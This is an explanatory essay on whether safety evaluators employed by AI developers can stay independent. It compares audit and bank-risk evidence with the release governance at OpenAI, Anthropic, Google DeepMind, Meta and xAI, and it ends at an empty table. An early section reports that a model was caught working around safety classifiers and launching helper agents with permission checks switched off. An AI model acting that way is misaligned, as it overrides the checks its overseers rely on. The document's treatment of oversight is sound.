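# Can safety evaluators employed by an AI developer stay independent of it?

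## What in-house safety evaluators do and what independence means

An in-house safety evaluator is an employee of an AI developer who tests the company's models or safeguards for danger, or judges the results. A developer here is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains and releases the most capable AI models. Its managers draw on the evaluators' findings when they make the release decision, which is whether to deploy a model inside the company or to the public. A release can be worth billions of dollars, so the evaluators' employer gains if they find little wrong.

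Independence means that an in-house evaluator can choose tests, reach a finding, report it and have it heard without the employer's commercial interest changing the result. Most people have some of this independence, but not all of it.

### What evaluators test

Developers generally work from a safety framework, a published policy that specifies which test results require which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical two-stage process in which internal teams measure a model's capabilities, then assess whether the company's mitigations are adequate. Third parties may support either stage.

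Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes in-house evaluators' work in some detail. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Some measured dangerous capabilities, such as two biology tasks in which the model had to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these tasks, where Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. In red-teaming exercises, outside and internal experts tried to develop attack scenarios with the model's help and rated how much it added to what they could do alone. For much of this testing, they used a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question can appear not to know the answer.

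Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to get past the filters that block certain requests in the public version of the model. They look, too, for misaligned behaviour, which is conduct that the developer and the user did not intend, such as deception or evading oversight. To find it, Anthropic combined an automated audit of the model's behaviour with monitoring of its use inside the company. Through the monitoring, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers and, more rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

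The findings go into system cards and risk reports. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model. A risk report is an assessment of the dangers of the developer's models and practices, and need not accompany a release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered all the company's models as of mid-July.

### One result, from test to publication

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks. Its safety framework requires it to restrict access to any model that makes people with a basic science education "substantially" better at a certain hazardous laboratory procedure. An evaluator tests whether the new model does so. (The company, the evaluator and her numbers are invented.) Even if nobody lies, the company's interest in launching on time can change the outcome at six points: the choice of test, the time and access she gets to run it, the interpretation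 of the result, the write-up, the release decision, and publication.

She could put a few hundred multiple-choice questions to the model, which takes an afternoon. Or she could run an uplift trial, in which one group of volunteers attempts the procedure (or a harmless stand-in) with the model's help and another group has only web search. The trial tests something much closer to the risk the framework addresses, but it is much slower. Her manager doubts that they would learn anything new from it, since the previous model passed. Sometimes that is a good reason to skip a trial. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It also intends to retire a test of whether models can evade DNA-synthesis screening, because it doubts that the scores track whether the designs would work biologically. But a company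 in a hurry will look harder for reasons to drop a test than to add one. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of advanced AI, makes the stronger charge that developers scope evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, at the expense of finding failures.

Suppose an in-house evaluator gets approval for a trial. She asks for 200 volunteers, eight weeks and a helpful-only copy of the final model. The sales team has already given customers the launch date, so she gets 40 volunteers, three weeks and a copy of an earlier version. She will learn less than she would have from the trial she asked for, even though nobody told her to find less.

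Of the 20 volunteers who use the model, 11 (55%) complete the procedure, compared with 6 (30%) of the 20 who work without it, a difference of 25 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that the data leave plausible) runs from about −5 to +55 points. If the evaluator had tested 200 people and seen the same rates, the interval would have run from about 12 to 38 points, which excludes zero. One colleague can correctly say that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, and another can correctly say that the best estimate is a near doubling of the success rate. Which of them prevails depends on whether the evaluator must show that the model is dangerous or the company must show that it is not.

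Real test results also leave room for discretion. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. But discretion does not always favour the launch. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it took the cautious option and treated the model as if it could.

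In the first draft of her trial write-up, the evaluator reports that the model nearly doubled the success rate in a study too small to rule out a larger effect. After comments from a product manager and a lawyer, every sentence in the document is still true, but the summary now reports that the study found no statistically significant uplift, and the near-doubling has moved to an appendix.

The executive who decides on release reads the summary and weighs a delay, whose timing and cost are known, against a harm that may never happen. Even an executive who takes the finding seriously can defensibly proceed by concluding that the existing filters cover the risk. Anthropic notes that where it already has the necessary mitigations in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. That makes sense if the filters work, but the decision then depends more on the safeguard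 tests, which were shaped by the same choices of scope, time and wording.

The last step is the system card. The company has good reason to leave out details of a hazardous procedure, but it also cuts the size of the groups and the fact that the evaluator had wanted 200 people. Readers see one reassuring sentence, and a fact-checker would find no errors in the card. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely establish from public information about AI systems the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

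### Kinds of independence

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divided the independence of software checkers into three parts. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in building the system, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation and decide what to test, how, and when. Financial independence means somebody outside the development project controls their budget.

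These carry over to AI with some adjustment. Technical independence becomes independence of judgement, which means the evaluator interprets 11 against 6 as she would if the model belonged to a rival. Managerial independence becomes organisational independence, which depends on the reporting line, the chain of people who direct her work, set her pay and can dismiss her. For an employee, financial independence has to cover her own salary and shares as well as her team's budget. Publication independence, control over what the write-up says and who gets to read it, needs a separate category. The National Research Council didn't include one, though it did advise checkers to present their findings to the developers and the developers' managers at the same time, which gives the developers no chance to filter the findings first.

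An evaluator can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. She may be organisationally independent because she reports straight to the board, but still interpret the trial as her colleagues do after five years among people who think the risk is overblown. Conversely, she may judge the trial soundly, but a product manager rewrites her summary.

The National Research Council thought checkers could keep some independence inside the developer's company if they answered to a different level of management from the developers, although they would remain subject to "the pressures of corporate profit and expediency". If both groups answered to the same managers, any independence would come solely from the checkers' diligence and integrity. NASA's current rule on checking the software of its most important projects, *SWE-141*, is stricter. The checking organisation cannot belong to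 a company associated with the developer, so no in-house evaluator at an AI developer would qualify.

Independence is different from competence, though the two are easy to confuse. An outsider with no ties to the company may report that a dangerous model is harmless because they are bad at getting it to show what it can do. Independence is also different from authority, the power to stop a release. Independent evaluators need their findings to be heard, but they don't need the final say. Management may listen to an independent evaluator and still release the model, while an executive who can veto the release may not be independent because they own a lot of company stock.

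### The three lines model

Companies in other industries often sort these roles using the three lines model. Its best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, and groups people by what they do about risk. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists, in compliance or security for example, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and answers to the board of directors instead of to management. The IIA reissued the model on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*), and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure stayed the same.

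Several concrete arrangements separate internal audit from the second line. In the version that stood until July, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can meet the head without management present. Auditors have free access to people and data, and do not vouch for activities they recently ran. Second-line staff may also report to the board, but the IIA held that they are "never fully independent from management" because their work forms part of management's decisions.

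In-house evaluators do not fit neatly into this scheme. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, put research leads and product managers in the first line, and risk, legal and compliance teams in the second. He wrote that technical safety teams could take on second-line duties, but that they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management and arguably should not be. An evaluator who challenges a product team's claims is doing second-line work. If she also helps to build the filters she tests, she is doing first-line work too. In either case she is not part of internal audit, though Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that developers set up an internal audit unit.

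Schuett reports that critics of the model think second-line staff sit too close to the people pursuing profit and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Critics also complain that dividing responsibility for risk among several groups leaves nobody really in charge of it. He found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. It is useful mainly for showing who answers to whom.

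### The case for employing evaluators, and the case against relying on them

The first argument for having evaluators on the payroll is that employees usually have more access than outsiders. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which tells them little about how a developer monitors and contains the AI agents it uses internally. The paper proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments.

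Evaluators inside the company can also work faster. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the farther its software checkers sat from the development team, the longer their findings took to reach the team. Internal checkers also already know the system, which saves time and money. Schuett adds that external auditors may lack context, that companies hesitate to share sensitive research with them, and that an audit usually covers only one point in time. An internal evaluator can test successive versions during training and raise a problem when fixing it takes a few days' work. By the time an outsider sees a nearly finished model, the company may have announced the launch.

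The same closeness is also a reason not to rely on these evaluators. The National Research Council warned that checkers who share an employer and a culture with the developers are prone to errors of omission, and peer pressure can delay the reporting of bad news. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", which is an overstatement, because a commercial incentive makes some outcomes more likely without dictating any of them. The strength of that incentive must depend on who sets the evaluator's pay, deadline and wording. The paper also argues that internal testers, mostly adult technical professionals, look for the failures that people like themselves can imagine. This is a fair point about competence, but an outside team of similar people would have the same blind spot.

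A developer can also influence evaluators who work outside it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that outside evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which control its terms, and that limits on evaluators' information and time weaken the findings.

A harder objection to answer is that outsiders have reason to distrust in-house evaluations even if every evaluator is scrupulous. Brundage and colleagues argue that third parties are right to doubt companies that check their own work, given the record of this practice in other industries. A board member who wonders why a trial had 40 volunteers and not 200 can call the evaluator in and ask. Customers, insurers and governments have only the system card, which doesn't let them tell a careful evaluation from one cut short by the launch date.

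## Reporting lines: evidence from banks and internal audit

An evaluator who asks for 200 volunteers and gets 40 can appeal to the next person up her reporting line. If that person is also responsible for the launch date, the appeal is unlikely to succeed. An obvious remedy is to have the evaluator report to someone else, such as the board of directors. Banks and internal auditors have tried this long enough to produce some evidence, but that evidence supports the idea less firmly than its advocates suggest.

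### What a boss controls

The person a checker reports to can influence her work without changing her findings. Whoever approves the work plan can assign her to examine something harmless, and whoever sets the budget decides whether she can afford the slow test or only the quick one. Control over pay and dismissal is less visible, because a checker who knows who decides her bonus feels pressure even if no one threatens her. One manager often holds all these powers, but a company can split them and give some or all of them to the board.

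The reporting line also affects what the board hears. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer, the executive who monitors a company's risks, tells the board how large those risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. Her private meetings with the board matter because a director who asks whether anyone has pressed her to drop a finding will probably get a more useful answer when the chief executive isn't in the room.

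Heads of internal audit commonly report to both the board and an executive, often the chief executive, an arrangement known as dual reporting. They answer to the board on matters of substance, including the audit plan and their own pay, usually through its audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts and controls. The executive handles administrative matters, such as expenses, leave and office space. The split is practical because directors who meet a few times a year can't run a department day to day.

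But the administrative boss keeps some leverage. An executive who cannot cut a board-approved budget can still leave vacancies open for months or delay access to a system. And if the directors approve whatever pay rise the chief executive proposes, the head of audit in practice has one boss, the chief executive. To judge how independent the head of audit is, it helps to know who decided her last bonus and whether the board has ever rejected a cut to her audit plan, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

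### Risk officers at US banks

The financial crisis of 2007–08 let researchers see whether banks with stronger risk officers lost less. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used annual reports and other filings to build an index of how strong each company's risk management was from 1994 to 2009. Four of the index's six components describe the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether the officer ranks as an executive, whether the officer is among the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two describe the board committee that oversees risk: whether any of its independent members has worked in finance, and whether it meets more often than average.

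Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% less tail risk the following year, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. The reduction was 13.2% when they compared each company only with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as a long-standing culture of caution. Companies with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

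These are correlations. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make fewer reckless loans, even if the officer has little influence on the loans. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The companies that had suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than their peers over the following decade and did not strengthen it any faster, so their way of doing business apparently persisted despite their losses.

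To get better evidence of causation, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each company's risk management index from how much *other* companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The predicted index was still associated with lower losses. This makes a company's own appetite for risk a less likely explanation, because that appetite should not affect what its peers did. However, the method assumes that changes at similar-sized companies had no other connection with a company's later losses. That is hard to be sure of, because banks of similar size often enter the same lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk management restrains risk-taking and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk drive both its risk management and its risk-taking, but they concede that these two effects are very difficult to separate. A later review, *The Role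 of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), likewise concludes that a bank's wider governance seems to determine how strong its risk management is.

The index also leaves out the reporting line. It measures the risk officer's rank and pay and the quality of the board committee, which tend to accompany a good reporting line but could exist without one. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's quality. The job title by itself counted for little, since by 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994.

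Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. Of 372 US banks, only 85, mostly large, disclosed enough detail. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The average bank of the 85 lost 26% of its share value between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, Aebi and colleagues estimated that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did 24 to 33 percentage points better than the 72 banks with neither arrangement. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did an estimated 28 to 37 points worse than those 72.

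The direction of this result fits the theory, but its size calls for caution. It implies a gap of more than 50 points between two groups of banks, about twice the average loss, and is based on only 13 banks. Changing one person's boss could hardly have that much effect. The comparison with the other 72 banks is also odd. Before the crisis, according to Aebi and colleagues, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. If a risk officer's access to power protects a bank, banks where the officer reported to the chief executive should have done better than these, but they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives focused on growth and neglected risk. That may be so, but those six banks may also have differed from the rest in ways the data do not capture. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not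 rule this out statistically.

Aebi and colleagues also found that banks with more independent directors fared no better in the crisis, and on some estimates fared worse. They suspect that boards had pushed managers to maximise shareholder value by taking risks that later went wrong. A risk officer who reports to such a board instead of to management still answers to people with a commercial interest. A dedicated risk committee did not help by itself either. On one estimate, a bank with such a committee did better than a bank with none only if the committee met more than six times a year. The average committee met about four times.

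A board may also see little benefit from strong checkers until a crisis comes. Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with a higher index had better share returns during the crisis but not in other years, and Aebi and colleagues warn that giving risk officers more power may reduce performance in normal times. An AI developer that has never had a catastrophe is in a similar position to a bank in normal times, and its directors will find it easier to estimate the cost of a delayed launch than the harm the delay prevented.

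### Pressure on auditors who answer to the board

Internal auditors are a useful test because their profession already tells companies to have them report to the board. *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, describes a survey of heads of internal audit in North America by Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor there, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte. The survey had 494 respondents, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2015). Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of them had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, 49.0% had been told to stay away from a high-risk area, and 31.5% had been sent to low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else. The pressure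 included threats of dismissal and cuts to the audit team's staff and budget.

Senior people try to influence where auditors look nearly as often as what they report. An AI evaluator's manager can do the same by removing a test from the plan, which leaves less trace than editing a report. But the survey's "at least once" can cover a whole career, and its figures don't show how many auditors obeyed or compare those who report to the board with those who report only to management. More than half of audit chiefs had faced pressure, so a reporting line to the board does not stop managers from trying, though there might have been more pressure without it.

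A later survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors drew 14,518 respondents from 166 countries. CFO, a publication for finance executives, reported that 23% of them had been instructed to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed to be valid. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two figures to get a "pressure score" of 34%, which treats every refusal as a yes. Without the refusals, the share is about 26%. This share is probably lower than in the North American survey partly because only about a quarter of the respondents were heads of audit, and executives who want a report changed are more likely to approach the head than a junior colleague. The institute recruited people through its email lists, newsletters and social media, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for all auditors.

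*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) reports an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. The experiment varied whether they reported to the audit committee or to management. When the risk was high, auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting it to the audit committee. They also gave lower assessments of the risk when they reported to the committee than when they reported to management, although reporting to the committee is meant to have the opposite effect.

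The researchers set the reporting line themselves, so this result avoids the main weakness of the bank studies, which is that cautious companies may choose different reporting lines from reckless ones. But the auditors were judging a hypothetical case, and in a real one they would have had more time, colleagues to consult and more to lose. One plausible reason for the result is that sending a high rating to the audit committee amounts to accusing managers the auditor has to keep working with, whereas if the rating goes to those managers, they and the auditor can treat it as a problem to fix together.

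If evaluators at AI developers react the same way, a board that hears from them only in emergencies may get softened reports. Regular contact would help, because a bad result seems less like an accusation when it arrives in the same monthly report as the good ones. The National Research Council advised that software checkers give their findings to developers and their managers at the same time. For the same reason, evaluators could send their findings to the board at that time too. They would then no longer have to decide whether a result was alarming enough to bypass a manager.

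### Wells Fargo

The sales scandal at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, shows what can happen when risk staff report to the business they check. Branch employees had steep sales targets, and for years some met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to US authorities. It later estimated that employees might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorised accounts between 2009 and 2016. Its independent directors commissioned an investigation and published the findings in April 2017.

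The branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, whose risk officer reported to the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, and had only a secondary reporting line to the chief risk officer at headquarters. Tolstedt was responsible for sales figures that a stricter check on new accounts would have lowered, and she supervised the person who would have had to insist on that check. According to the investigation, Tolstedt disliked being challenged or hearing bad news, and even senior people in the division were often afraid to disagree with her. Risk and other control staff at headquarters were used to deferring to the divisions. The directors learned only from the 2016 settlement that the bank had fired about 5,300 employees over improper sales.

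This arrangement could fail without anyone ordering the divisional risk officer to ignore the problem. The bank knew about individual cases of misconduct and dismissed people for them, but it had nobody who both knew the branches well and was independent enough of the sales targets to tell the board that the targets were causing the misconduct. After the scandal, the bank moved divisional risk staff under the chief risk officer.

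The reporting line does not explain the whole scandal. The investigation mainly blamed the sales targets and the pressure that managers applied to meet them. Wells Fargo's internal auditors had a line to the board and the independence that the divisional risk officer lacked, but they asked too narrow a question. They reviewed the controls meant to catch improper sales and generally judged them effective, without trying to find out why so many employees were cheating.

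An in-house evaluator who reports to the executive responsible for launching a model is in much the same position as the divisional risk officer. Moving her to a separate safety team helps if the head of that team isn't also responsible for the launch. Even then, someone needs to check whether the tests address the right risk and whether the team ran them properly.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

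Schuett proposes that AI developers give this task to an internal audit unit. When he revised his paper in 2024, none of the leading developers seemed to have such a unit. In-house evaluators would stay, and the auditors would examine how the company decides which capabilities to test. They would also sit in on discussions of the results to challenge interpretations that favour the launch. They could also use early results to predict later ones, to find out how far the tests generalise.

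Schuett would also have internal auditors check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Such frameworks can commit a developer to pause if its safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. Since a pause is extremely costly, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and may comply with the framework only superficially. Auditors could discover this through meetings, interviews and documents. In the invented trial, an auditor would compare the request for 200 volunteers with the approval for 40, and the evaluator's first draft with the published summary. She could then tell the board what she found without asking the product manager.

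Gomez and colleagues work out what such a unit would examine. Audits of the model would check whether dangerous-capability tests are valid and whether filters work under attack. These address the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists and their results go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, stay valid for longer. Audits of governance cover who may approve a release or overrule a safety recommendation, and whether warnings reach the board. They cost the least, but auditors who stop there can end up approving good paperwork and missing failures in practice. Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, but attackers exploited a known software flaw that it had not fixed.

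How much the auditors can conclude depends on what they get to see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, and the security risk generally rises from the first to the last:

| Information | Examples | What it lets auditors judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is supposed to make and oversee decisions |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether the controls would work if staff followed them |
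| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow them in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, evaluation results, system logs | Whether the tests and technical safeguards work |

A developer may have a good reason to refuse auditors access to technical information, since stolen model weights could do great harm, or it may not want scrutiny. The auditors may be unable to tell which. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions, which would address much of the concern about theft. If the developer still refuses, they want auditors to state in their report how this limits their conclusions.

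There is a similar trade-off in whether to staff the unit with employees or an outside firm. Employees can work inside the company's security perimeter and know how it operates in practice, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the developer has to share more sensitive data with it, and its judgement may suffer if it hopes to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

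Few people know both AI and auditing, as Schuett also notes. A developer can most easily find technical skill in its own safety team, but members of that team might then audit controls they recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues would require a cooling-off period first. That protects against auditors reviewing their own recent work, but an auditor may still hesitate to criticise former colleagues or a department she hopes to rejoin.

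Speed is a problem for both proposals. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. They suggest more frequent audits for the areas that change fastest, automated monitoring of system logs, and rapid reviews after unexpected events. But a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and the invented developer planned to launch in six. Unless it delayed the launch, the auditors would be reviewing a decision it had already carried out. More audits also mean more interviews and document requests for the evaluators, who may already be short of time.

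Schuett concedes that management can capture internal auditors, so that their judgement or conduct drifts towards the interests of the people they check. The audit unit is formally independent of senior managers, but managers often find informal ways to influence it, and he describes staying independent as a constant challenge for every internal audit unit. He therefore recommends using outside auditors as well, and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary because developers should not be left to adopt such checks voluntarily. Neither he nor Gomez and colleagues could test their proposals at an AI developer. The case for the proposals rests on professional standards and on experience in other industries, including those whose auditors reported so much pressure.

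The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, already asks them to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage their most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues read the code as letting developers decide how to organise this work. A developer could therefore send its board the required reports while the chief executive chooses the person who writes them, sets her pay and can dismiss her.

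## Who decides on release, and how much time and staff evaluators get

At the leading AI developers, the chief executive or a small group of executives usually decides whether to release a model. In-house evaluators supply the evidence, and an internal body may recommend for or against release, but in most companies management can go ahead without that body's agreement. Management also sets the evaluators' schedule, staffing and computing power, so it can weaken their work without overruling a finding.

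### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the report and either judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, or asks for deeper research. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. After reading a separate report on the safeguards, the group recommends deployment, stronger safeguards or a more limited release, or asks for more tests.

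At OpenAI, the final decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person can accept a risk that the group thinks is too high, or decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The same person appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI says the terms are short to bring in fresh perspectives, but they also allow an executive who is tired of a member's objections to wait for the term to end instead of dismissing the member.

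In the hypothetical trial, the Safety Advisory Group could ask for the 160 missing volunteers, and the chief executive could launch without them. Some of OpenAI's rules would make such an override harder to hide. The company commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so those who asked could learn of the override.

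OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers readers to the company's 2025 rules for details of who decides. Under those rules, the chief executive is responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

At OpenAI, the main check on the chief executive, Sam Altman, is the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024. He left that September, when it became an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported for the Verge. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members then were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the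 US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

The committee gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow the change. The group thinks the most important is a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions on safety and security. Without that rule, a director who wanted to delay a launch would have to weigh the danger against the cost to shareholders.

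The agreements also keep the Safety and Security Committee in the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on the board. This separation was limited at first, because all the Foundation's other directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

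Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee can also demand more information than the company's leadership includes in its safety evaluation briefings, but the directors have to know what to ask for.

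Power over a chief executive can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. A director who considers blocking a release has reason to fear a similar outcome, although this dispute was not about a particular release.

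### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive has shared the release decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, evaluators' findings went into a capability report, which other staff could challenge. The chief executive and the officer then made the final determination, and had to send it to the board with the report before going ahead. Requiring the chief executive to get someone's agreement is a stronger check than requiring him to hear their advice. But Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic, not an outsider. That gives him less reason to fear the chief executive than an ordinary employee has, but it also means he would lose more if the company fell behind.

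The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the possible consequences of an evaluator's finding. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to stop training a model that crossed certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped that pledge partly because it saw little sense in binding itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes risk reports that explain why it has decided to proceed.

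The change could affect evaluators in two opposite ways. When a result can block a launch, everyone with an interest in the launch has a reason to dispute it, and the evaluator feels that pressure as she writes. When the result only informs a judgement, she may find it easier to report plainly, but the decision-makers have more room to discount her findings. Which effect is larger depends on how fully they must explain their decision, and to whom.

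Anthropic has tightened its approval rules for decisions that rest partly on a marginal risk argument, which holds that releasing a risky model adds little danger because rivals already sell similar ones. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve such decisions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival, but the conditions do not include board approval.

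The Trust has five members with no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a plan in which the trustees could select and remove some directors and would eventually control a majority of the board seats. They had that majority by the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. According to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026), Anthropic also let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers in April 2026. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy again on 26 May.

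The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board, which matters because the board can replace the chief executive. But trustees who opposed a launch six weeks away could hardly choose new directors and have them intervene in time. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

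The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate, when a model reaches a threshold for severe risk. Google may release the model, or use it internally on a large scale, only after a corporate governance body within the company accepts the argument. Google DeepMind has two councils that do such work. Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led the AGI Safety Council.

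A body that must approve a release is in a stronger position than one that only advises, but these councils consist of company insiders, and Google does not publish their votes. Google's "assurance" tests, run lower in the company, may provide a more useful separation. According to Google's technical reports on the Gemini models, a group outside the model's development team runs these tests. The group keeps its test questions from the developers and shares only general findings, so the developers cannot train the model to pass.

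Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 describes a simpler process. Research and product teams, with other reviewers where needed, assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Senior leaders then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so a director who opposed him would be unlikely to prevail for long.

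xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied more on numbers. The company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Fixed limits leave less room to reinterpret an awkward result, but xAI chose both the tests and the limits, and the MASK limit would allow a model that lied almost half the time. The company planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular risks, but did not give a separate safety body a say over release.

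The table uses Anthropic's 2025 rules for who decides on release, and its 2026 rules for the approval needed from the board and Trust.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse it | Who appoints and removes these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
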